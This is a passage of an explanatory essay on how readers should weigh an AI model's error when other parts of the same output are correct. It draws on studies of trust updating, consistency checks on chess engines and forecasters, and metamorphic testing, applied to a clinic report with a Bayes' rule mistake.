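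So the objection is right that an error next to a correct use doesn't prove the concept is missing, but it doesn't follow that we should trust a model as we would a person who makes the same error. When we excuse a colleague's slip, we usually know how often she slips, and we expect her to catch many slips herself. Norman notes that people often notice a slip as they make it, or just before. Hospitals and other workplaces also have procedures designed around the errors people tend to make. A model can earn similar trust, but someone has to measure its error rate and set up checks that suit its errors.

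### Do AI errors still come out of nowhere?

Whether existing checks suit a model depends on how closely its errors resemble human ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that the resemblance is poor. Human errors tend to come at the edge of a person's knowledge, so one calculus error probably means there are others. People also make more errors when tired, and someone who is bad at calculus will often admit to not knowing the answer. Schneier and Sanders write that language models' errors come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics, and that the models are just as confident when they are wrong. A business therefore can't assume that a model that explains what makes a product profitable will also remember what money is.

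If errors had no pattern, the row with a known, independent slip rate would be the right one. The staff could learn nothing about the rest of the report from the error on test B, except what it implied about the overall rate.

The claim that AI models' errors don't cluster no longer holds, if it ever did. GPT-6.2 Astra did badly on a few families of questions, and one of the models that Kim and colleagues tested had trouble with the fraction 2/7. Errors in visual perception form a broader cluster, which a user could learn to expect.

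Some of the models' errors also resemble human ones. Studdiford and Lupyan also gave their questions to 46 language models, and found that people and models tended to fail on the same ones. Across the different kinds of question, participants' accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best. People don't always admit ignorance when they are wrong either, since some participants defended their wrong answers.

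The strongest models in that study were less like people, mainly because they avoided errors that people often made. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%. A model that makes few errors can share fewer of them with people, so this doesn't show that its remaining errors are strange. But it does mean that a user can't reliably predict where such a model will fail from which questions people find hard.

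That part of Schneier and Sanders's argument still holds. Errors cluster, but often around features that a person wouldn't think to check, such as a particular fraction, so users can find it hard to tell these clusters from randomness.

When a model's errors cluster by question type, an error is evidence mainly about other questions of the same type. Suppose a model never errs on 93% of question types and errs 30% of the time on the rest, which is roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's record on the exam. The chance that its next answer is right is about 98%, and one correct answer hardly changes that. One error shows that the question belongs to an error-prone type, so the chance of a correct answer drops to 70% for other questions of that type but does not change for questions of other types.

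The error on test B should therefore lower the clinic staff's confidence most in the tests that resemble test B. But they don't know which resemblance matters. It could be the 2% prevalence, the 95% sensitivity or a phrase in the request. Until they know more, they have to treat every other use of Bayes' rule in the report as a possible member of the same cluster.

### False in one thing, false in everything?

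A more drastic response would be to throw the whole report away, following the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). Under the strict form of this maxim, a witness who says one false thing loses all credibility.

United States courts that still use the maxim generally apply it only when a witness lied deliberately about something that matters to the case. Even then, jurors may reject the rest of the testimony but don't have to. California's standard jury instructions, for example, also allow jurors to accept the part they think is true and ignore the rest. John Henry Wigmore, a leading American scholar of evidence, considered the maxim worthless, partly because jurors were already free to do what it permits.

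These limits exist for a good reason. A witness who lies about where she was has shown that she is willing to deceive the court, and the same motive could affect the rest of her testimony. If she misremembers the colour of a car, that shows only that her memory for such details is imperfect. Honest witnesses make such errors so often that a strict rule would exclude a great deal of true testimony.

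The same reasoning applies to the clinic's report without any assumption about the model's motives. An error should count against other parts of the report to the extent that its cause could have affected them. An unlucky draw on test B affects only the passages that build on the 95%. A wrong version of Bayes' rule could affect every calculation that needs the rule, but it gives the staff little reason to doubt the spelling of the patients' names. If they had evidence that the model was deliberately misleading them, they would have reason to doubt the whole report.

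Jurors often have to decide whether to believe a witness because they have no other way to find out what happened. But the clinic's staff have the figures for test A, and 9 ÷ 98 is 9.2% whatever the model wrote about test B. The error gives them no reason to discard a result they have checked, but it does give them a reason to check the other calculations before anyone uses them.

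## How do people change their trust after seeing a model succeed or fail?

A reader who sees the correct 9.2% for test A will probably form an expectation about the model's answer for test B before reading it. Researchers have measured these expectations by showing people one of a model's answers and asking how well the model would do on another question. People seem to judge models much as they judge other people, which can lead them to expect too much or too little.

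### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person a model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, and the survey didn't name any model.

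For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents' second estimate was the same as their first. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would lead people to change their estimate, and showed respondents more of those. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

People's reactions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A predictor that used only whether the model's answer was right scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT also predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

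These expectations matter because people use them to decide which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics, and so give it single-variable calculus too. The user then gets more wrong answers from the second model than from the first, even though the second is at least as good on every question.

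To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them against BERT's estimates of what people would believe. If *b* is a person's belief that an answer will be right, the score is

*b* if the model is right, and α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

The weight α is higher when mistakes are more serious. Each value of α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when *b* is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers rescaled the average scores to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the worst at 99%, 0.379. The much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best score at 99%, 0.392.

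That is a small difference, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, and GPT-4 was still ahead at a threshold of 90%. At 99%, nearly all of the score depends on the questions a model gets wrong. The scores imply that people would have given even the wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right, whichever model they came from. So the evidence that people fail to foresee a model's errors is stronger than the evidence that GPT-4 misled them more than weaker models did.

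In one example that resembles the clinic's problem, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out who was playing where after teammates swapped positions in a soccer match but failed on an almost identical puzzle. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would solve the other puzzle. The puzzles were in separate prompts, but a reader who trusts the figure for test B because the figure for test A is right makes the same inference.

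### What people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. If so, people should treat a failure on an easy problem as strong evidence of low ability, and a success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability. This makes sense for students, since strong ones rarely fail easy problems and weak ones rarely solve hard ones.

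The researchers tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average adult, and did about equally well on those that people found easy and those that they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its results expected a different pattern, as did the 222 who made predictions about a randomly chosen person:

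| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predicted for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual success rate | about 80% | about 80% |

Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on another problem, and revised their estimate. A success raised the estimate more if the other problem was hard, and a failure lowered it more if that problem was easy. Based on the reported regressions, the revisions for easy and hard problems differed by about 13 percentage points after a success but only 5 after a failure. The evidence that difficulty affects people's revisions is therefore stronger for successes than for failures.

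Whether this is a mistake depends on the model. How hard people found a question didn't predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 would fail it, but Studdiford and Lupyan found that people and many newer models tended to fail on the same questions. What people find hard is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about a model. But the best current models still fail some elementary questions, and someone who saw one of those failures might well conclude too much from it.

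Dreyfuss and Raux also studied reactions to real errors by Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so a typical error is a good answer to the wrong question. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges each, in which the first three answers were helpful and the last two were useless. Half the participants saw useless answers that a person might give after misunderstanding the question, and the other half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated about equally useless. For example, when a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, the more reasonable error was advice on where to install the seat, and the stranger one was advice on brands of baby food.

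The strange errors lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used the chatbot. Those percentages represent about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

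Dreyfuss and Raux think the stronger reaction is misplaced because most of Dewey's answers are useful. That is a good reason not to give up on Dewey after two errors, but it doesn't show that strange errors and reasonable ones predict the next error equally well.

### Does experience correct these beliefs?

In a third experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more chance to learn. Participants assigned each of 60 maths problems to either a person or an AI, and found out after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of the problems, whether they were easy or hard for people. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones.

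When the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Using the AI for easy problems too lowered the expected score from 7.8 correct answers out of ten to 6.6. The two groups had only 59 and 58 people, but people in an earlier, larger sample also overused the AI less when it was presented as a black box, although this presentation did not make them more likely to choose the best policy.

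*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked beliefs more closely. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task, saw the correct answer every time, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next trial.

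Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70% and is as confident in it as if it were based on ten earlier results. One failure should lower the estimate to about 64%, but someone who adjusts half as far would lower it only to about 67%.

Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers' standard is that a rational person would start afresh with each task, which seems too strict, since a system's record on one task can be weak evidence about another. But the carry-over could easily mislead the clinic's staff if the model writes excellent letters and they expect its calculations to be just as good.

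People may react more strongly to errors than to successes. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence labels for chatbots, found that participants' trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when they learned a response was correct and fell by an average of 1.42 points when they learned it was wrong. The larger drop could be reasonable, since an error is stronger evidence than a success when errors are rare.

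People also differ widely in how their trust changes, which averages hide. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. One participant in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) stopped using an automatic fact-checker for the rest of the session after its first verdict was wrong. Its verdicts matched the researchers' 71% of the time, only slightly less often than the participants' own verdicts did (76%). Other participants judged the parts of an output separately, trusting the tool's written conclusions while ignoring its broken charts. However, a broken chart is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

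### Do readers check less after seeing good work?

If good work makes readers less careful, a correct passage could help a later error go unnoticed. Most of the evidence on this concerns explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictional AI system. These are the results for responses without links to sources:

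| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67% | 78% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78% | 83% |
| Would ask a follow-up question after a correct answer | 71% | 28% |
| Would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65% | 28% |

The wrong answers were so popular because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. An explanation made people more willing to accept an answer and much less inclined to ask about it, whether or not the answer was right.

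Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One response said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which means about half live there. People still agreed with these contradictory responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions probably helped people notice the errors, but the researchers hadn't planted them, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

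*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model and trusted it more detected fewer errors in its reasoning, and that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. Trust may have made people careless, or they may have trusted the model because they had missed the errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests that both happen in a cycle. When a language model explained the AI's answers, participants trusted the AI more, accepted more of its answers and missed more errors. Explanations can be less harmful if they are less one-sided. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which had only 25 people per condition, the answers people accepted were least often wrong when the explanations gave the case for and against an answer.

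Some evidence also comes from everyday use. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or an app, with 8,621 in which it didn't. In the conversations with artifacts, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) and to question the model's reasoning (by 3.1 points). This is only a correlation, as Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* points out. Some users may also have tested an app by running it, which the conversation wouldn't show.

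In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research said they highly trusted its summaries without further human checking. Participants in *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), who had little experience with charts, tended to respond only after something seemed to have gone wrong. That habit would not catch the clinic's error, because 95% looks like an ordinary result.

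No study appears to have shown readers an output that applies a concept correctly in one part and incorrectly in a parallel part. The contradictory explanations come closest, but there the answer conflicts with its own evidence, and readers don't see two uses of the same method. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found that nearly all the experiments it reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, while few directly measured whether people doubted or checked it. Researchers could run a direct test by giving some readers the clinic's whole report and others only the passage on test B, then counting how many in each group redo the calculation.

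### Two opposite errors

No one has run that experiment yet, but existing evidence suggests that readers of the clinic's report could make two opposite mistakes. One is to trust the rest of the report because one part is impressive. Most of the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's study got the problem behind test A badly wrong, so a doctor who knows how hard it is may take the 9.2% as a sign of great skill. The neat working for test A may also make her less inclined to recalculate the figure for test B.

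Or they might discard sound work because they notice an error. This seems more likely when no person would make that error. Many doctors would have made the error on test B themselves, so the staff may forgive it too easily. If the model had instead added 10 sick patients to 990 healthy ones and got 1,100, they might have thrown out the whole report, including results they could have confirmed in a minute.

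## How does comparing parallel parts of an output find errors, and at what cost?

The clinic's staff can tell that something is wrong with the report before they know the right answer for test B. The passage on test A includes the healthy patients who test positive, but the passage on test B leaves them out, and no difference between the tests explains why.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the logic behind this kind of check. Take some questions x₁, x₂, … whose correct answers y₁, y₂, … nobody may know. A consistency rule then has the form

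if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds

If a person can verify that a relation P holds between several questions, the correct answers must satisfy a corresponding relation Q. If a model's answers break Q, they can't all be correct. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong.

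A valid rule for comparing two answers can still miss an obvious error. Prevalence and sensitivity are higher for test B, and the false-positive rate is lower, so a positive result on test B must mean a higher chance of disease than a positive result on test A. The report satisfies this rule despite its error, because it gives 95% for test B and 9.2% for test A.

A more precise rule uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds of disease after a positive result equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the sensitivity and divided by the false-positive rate. For test B, the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 99 and the multiplier is 19 instead of 10, so the final odds should be about 3.8 times those for test A. In the report they are almost 190 times as high. This rule catches the error, but it is Bayes' rule rearranged, so anyone who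 can use it could calculate the answer for test B directly. Readers will usually find it easier to compare how the two passages reach their answers than to compare the answers.

### Equivalent chess positions

Fluri and colleagues tried their method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any person. Leela scores a position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. A beginner can't say whether a score is right, but can often see that two positions must have the same score. If a player has only one legal move, for example, making it changes nothing about who should win. These are the shares of positions for which Leela's scores differed by more than a given amount:

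| Two positions that should score the same | Positions tested | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

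A difference of 0.5 is large enough to separate an even game from one in which a player can expect 75% of the points. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

The rows aren't directly comparable. The rotated boards were artificial positions without pawns, and the researchers recorded the largest difference among several versions of each one, which gave Leela more chances to fail. But all four rows show that an engine can be far better than its examiner and still make errors that the examiner can detect.

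When the researchers let Leela search eight times as much before scoring a position, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They found large failures more often by replacing random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those on which Leela was most inconsistent. This search found score differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% in a random sample. It found fewer small differences, but those matter less.

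Readers can also look first where errors are likely, even though they can't run a genetic algorithm on a report. In the clinic's report, that would be any answer with no working shown.

### Forecasts that can't all be right

Forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody knows the outcome yet. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. One check was whether the chances a model gave for an event and its opposite added up to 100%. GPT-4 missed that total by more than 20 percentage points on 10.9% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so on 52.6%. When the researchers reworded a question, GPT-4's forecasts differed by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases.

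GPT-4 seriously violated Bayes' rule in 58.8% of cases, but this figure shouldn't be compared with the 10.9% because the threshold was stricter. The researchers took the square root of the discrepancy before comparing it with 0.2, so a gap of just over 4 percentage points counted as serious. Such a gap may still matter, because the check compares the chances that two events both happen, which tend to be small. The researchers suggest that complex rules like this one may go on exposing errors as models improve.

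Making a model more consistent in one respect may not help in others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, serious violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) later put ten consistency rules on a common scale by treating forecasts as betting odds. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader who bets against both forecasts profits whoever wins. The researchers measured inconsistency by the size of that guaranteed profit. They counted a failure when the forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model,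 failed the test of opposites on 58% of questions taken from prediction markets.

More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but this depended on the rule. The correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error on the market questions was 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities. The correlation for the test of opposites was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. A model with no relevant knowledge could pass that test and two others by answering 50% to every question.

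Inconsistency persists in current models, although the best ones show very little of it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, for the chances that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one set of answers, the chance of a small fall was 40%, the chance of a small rise was 38.33%, and the chance of either was 81.67%, although the first two add up to 78.33%. The researchers calculated how far each model would have to move its probabilities to remove every such conflict. The largest move needed averaged about 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the most consistent model, and about 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

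*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) was more favourable, describing logical consistency as "largely mature" in most of the models it tested. The two results are compatible if one study counts discrepancies that the other would overlook. Someone using the forecasts can nearly always ignore an error of 0.2 points, but usually not one of 20 points.

### How programmers used the same idea

Programmers have long had to test software whose correct output they don't know. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. Checking that no shorter route exists can be as hard as finding the route. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from X to Y must equal the shortest distance from Y to X. A tester can run the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program has an error. Fluri and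 colleagues describe their method as a form of this *metamorphic testing*.

Chen and colleagues also recommend assuming that the program still contains an error and using correct results to decide what to test next. In one example, a program searches for a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly comparing it with a middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain it. An error sometimes makes the program discard one entry too many. It finds 25 correctly, but when the tester searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, it reports that neither is in the list. The clinic's staff could likewise treat the correct answer for test A as a reason to look closely at test B.

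Around 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that some programs can be tested almost entirely against themselves. Their best-known example concerns linear functions, such as multiplication by a fixed number, which satisfy

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two results add up to the third. As Moshkovitz (2016) notes in *Linearity Testing*, each round takes only three runs of the program, the fewest any test could use. A program that is far from linear will fail some rounds, so repeating the test makes such a program less likely to pass.

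In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, Warmbrand (2003) explains how a tester can use a program that passes to correct the program's remaining errors. Suppose the program gives wrong results for 1% of inputs, and x may be one of them. The tester picks a random number r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first. If the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, x + r is as random as r. Each run then has a 1% chance of hitting a bad input, so the difference is right at least 98% of the time. Taking the most common difference over several choices of r makes an error very unlikely.

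This works because the tester chooses the inputs at random, so an error on one input gives no information about whether the program errs on the others in the comparison. The parallel parts of a report aren't a random sample. Passing the linearity test also doesn't show that the program computes the right function. A program that triples every number passes even if it should double them, so the tester needs at least one known result.

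These methods require someone to know the rule. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues searched for errors in operating systems with millions of lines of code, where few of the rules were written down. They inferred the rules from the code and looked for two kinds of conflict.

Comparing two parts of a program can reveal a contradiction. If a line of code tests whether a pointer (a stored memory address) is empty, the programmer must have thought it might be. If an earlier line has already used that pointer without checking, one of the lines is probably wrong. Three simple checks of this type found 205 errors in one version of Linux, with 40 false alarms.

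The second is a departure from usual practice. If programmers follow one operation with another 999 times out of 1,000, the exception is probably an error. To rank such exceptions, the researchers calculated

z = (e/n − 0.9) ÷ √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ n)

where n is the number of cases and e is the number that follow the usual practice. A high z means that the practice is well established, so a departure from it deserves attention. For 999 cases out of 1,000, z is about 10. For one case out of two, it is about −2, and the two passages in the clinic's report therefore can't establish any practice. With two cases, only an outright conflict counts, and someone has to work out which passage is wrong.

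Some of the errors they found were local inconsistencies made by people. An operating system mustn't directly use an address supplied by a user's program, because a bad one could crash the machine or let an attacker take it over. Programmers have to copy the data with special functions instead. In several places in the OpenBSD operating system, programmers had given such a function its arguments in the wrong order, even though the code immediately above got the order right. In Linux, 55 routines that did the same job treated an address from the user as unsafe, but two others used it directly.

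### A procedure for one output

A reader can apply the same ideas to a single report, program or proof:

1. List every place where the output uses the concept, or should have used it. Include tables and summaries.
2. Line the uses up, and compare their inputs and steps as well as their results.
3. For each difference, ask whether something about the cases justifies it.
4. Settle the remaining differences by recalculating or consulting a source.

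For the clinic's report, the second step might produce this:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Chance of disease after a positive result | Chance of disease after a positive result |
| Uses the prevalence | Yes | No |
| Uses the false-positive rate | Yes | No |
| Working | Count of 1,000 patients | None |
| Result | 9.2% | 95% |

The results alone wouldn't look wrong, since two tests can easily differ that much. The rows above them show that the model treated the same question in two ways. At the third step, the staff would look for a reason for the different treatment, such as a note that test B is for patients referred by a specialist. The report gives a prevalence of 2% and no such note, so the different treatment isn't justified.

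To settle which figure is right, the staff can return to the count of 1,000 patients, in which 19 sick patients test positive. If 95% of all positive results came from sick patients, only one healthy patient could have tested positive. In the count, 49 healthy patients did, so the correct figure is 27.9%, not 95%. The staff should then correct anything in the report that relies on the 95%.

A careful reader who has never heard of Bayes' rule could notice that one passage uses three figures and the other apparently uses one, but deciding whether that difference is justified takes someone who knows why the prevalence matters. It would be a mistake to settle the question by changing test B to match test A in every respect, or by picking whichever passage sounds more confident.

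### How many errors should this find?

Suppose a model uses a concept twice, each use is simply right or wrong, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. If two wrong uses always look alike, there are three possible outcomes:

- Both are right, with a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.
- One is right and one is wrong, with a chance of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.
- Both are wrong, with a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

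The reader sees the two uses disagree in 18% of pairs and agree in the other 82%. Both uses are right in 81% of all pairs, so seeing them agree raises the chance that both are right from 81% to 98.8% (81/82).

The results depend on how often the model errs:

| Error rate per use | Pairs that disagree | Both right, before comparing | Both right, if they agree | Share of errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
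| 1% | 2% | 98% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 90% | 99.7% | 95% |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 30% | 42% | 49% | 84% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing two uses of a concept exposes an error in one whenever the other is right, so the method works best on models that are already reliable and helps little with a model that is wrong half the time.

When the answers are numbers, two wrong answers may also differ from each other. If a model that errs is equally likely to copy the sensitivity or to use another wrong method that gives a different result, half of the pairs with two errors will disagree. When a pair agrees, there is then a 99.4% chance that both answers are right.

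When two uses of a concept disagree, both become doubtful. At an error rate of 10%, the chance that the passage on test A is right falls from 90% to 50% once the reader sees that it conflicts with the passage on test B. The staff can quickly restore their confidence by checking the working given for test A. When two of three uses agree, the third is wrong 90% of the time and the majority is wrong the other 10%, which is the reasoning behind Engler and colleagues' second method.

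All of these figures assume independent errors, and errors that tend to occur together would make agreement less informative.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Nobody seems to have measured how many errors readers find by lining up the parallel parts of one output. The closest large trial compared answers to separate prompts. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and a smaller open model called Hermes 2. A typical test paraphrased a text or added an irrelevant sentence, and checked that the model's answer stayed the same. The researchers ran about 561,000 of these tests on material with known correct answers, so they could see what the comparison had missed:

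| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers fit the relation | about 53% | about 27% |
| Answers break the relation | about 11% | about 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the comparison flagged only about a quarter of those errors. If errors on the original and altered questions had been independent, it should have flagged at least 63% of them. Cho and colleagues explain that a model that gets the original wrong often gets the altered version wrong in a similar way.

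In one of the four tasks, which asked how two things mentioned in a text were related, the labels count some correct answers as wrong. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", but the data allowed only one answer. In the other three tasks, the comparison flagged between about an eighth and a little over a quarter of the wrong answers, so bad labels don't fully explain the low yield. These figures are for one comparison at a time, and altering the same question in several ways would catch more wrong answers.

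The comparison also found errors that the known answers couldn't reveal. In 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model got the altered version wrong. The researchers examined 967 alarms by hand and found that 62% were real errors. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all alarms may differ.

False alarms most often occurred because an alteration changed too much or too little. One test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile and counted a different answer as an error. In other cases, the software failed to recognise two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. A person comparing passages in a report would avoid many of these mistakes but would make others, such as treating legitimate differences between patients as errors. The models in this trial are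 now old, and comparison should find fewer errors in the output of a model that errs less often.

### Is comparison worth the effort?

Chen and colleagues require that building and checking a new test take less time than running the program, since otherwise the check may be impractical. A reader can use a similar standard, with recalculation as the alternative. These are the main options:

| | Reader's time | Expertise | Model calls | False alarms come from |
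|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing parallel parts | Read every use, recalculate the odd ones | Enough to judge which differences are justified | None | Justified differences |
| Asking the model again | Little, if software compares the answers | Little, until the answers disagree | One per repetition | Different wordings of the same answer |
| Re-deriving everything | Recalculate every use | Enough to do the work | None | The reader's own errors |
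| Running tests or a proof checker | Little, after the setup | Enough to write good tests or state the theorem | None | Faulty tests, or steps too brief for the checker |

Suppose a report uses Bayes' rule twenty times, and lining up each use with the others takes one minute. If two uses are wrong and two correct ones look wrong because they differ from the rest for legitimate reasons, the reader has to recalculate four. If each recalculation takes five minutes, comparing the uses and recalculating those four takes 40 minutes, while recalculating all twenty takes 100. If each recalculation takes one minute, the totals are 24 and 20 minutes. In this example, comparison saves time only if recalculating a use takes more than 1.25 times as long as lining it up. With only two tests, the clinic's staff might as well do both calculations.

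Asking the model the same question again takes the least thought, but it mainly finds errors that vary from run to run. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same questions four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the serious disagreements between answers to reworded questions. In the stock forecasts, 95% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging them removed little of the inconsistency. Asking related questions revealed conflicts that repetition would have missed.

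Comparison can also do more for accuracy than repetition does, if something examines the reasons behind a conflict. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had GPT-5.1 forecast an event along with several related ones, such as its opposite. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts together. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better:

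| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model revises related forecasts, with their reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% |
| Adjust the numbers until they are consistent | −2.8% |
| Trained model revises related forecasts, without their reasoning | −2.7% |

Forcing the numbers to agree removed every inconsistency but achieved less than a third of the best result. Paleka and colleagues had earlier found no reliable gain in accuracy from a similar adjustment to forecasts by GPT-4o mini. These results support the fourth step of the procedure, in which a conflict is a reason to re-examine both passages. The best method also required training the smaller model first, and the averages don't include that work.

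Preventing inconsistencies may take less work than finding them. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, gpt-oss-120b's forecasts became almost perfectly consistent. The clinic's staff could similarly ask for one table, with a row for each test and a column for each step of the count, before the model writes any prose. A missing step would show up as an empty cell. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so someone should check at least one row.

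When a calculation can be run, running it is better than comparing parts of the output. The staff could enter Bayes' rule in a spreadsheet once and apply it to every test, which would give 27.9% for test B whatever the model had written. Software tests can likewise check code, at least for the inputs they cover. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, so readers don't need to compare steps, but someone still has to confirm that the proof is of the right theorem.

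Other questions, such as whether a particular suspect should get bail, can't be checked by running a program. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide on bail for 1,560 real suspects, then changed details of their criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but then granted it, or was undecided, when the same suspect had a worse record. A reader who saw only one of those decisions would have had no reason to object to it.

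## Which errors does comparison miss?

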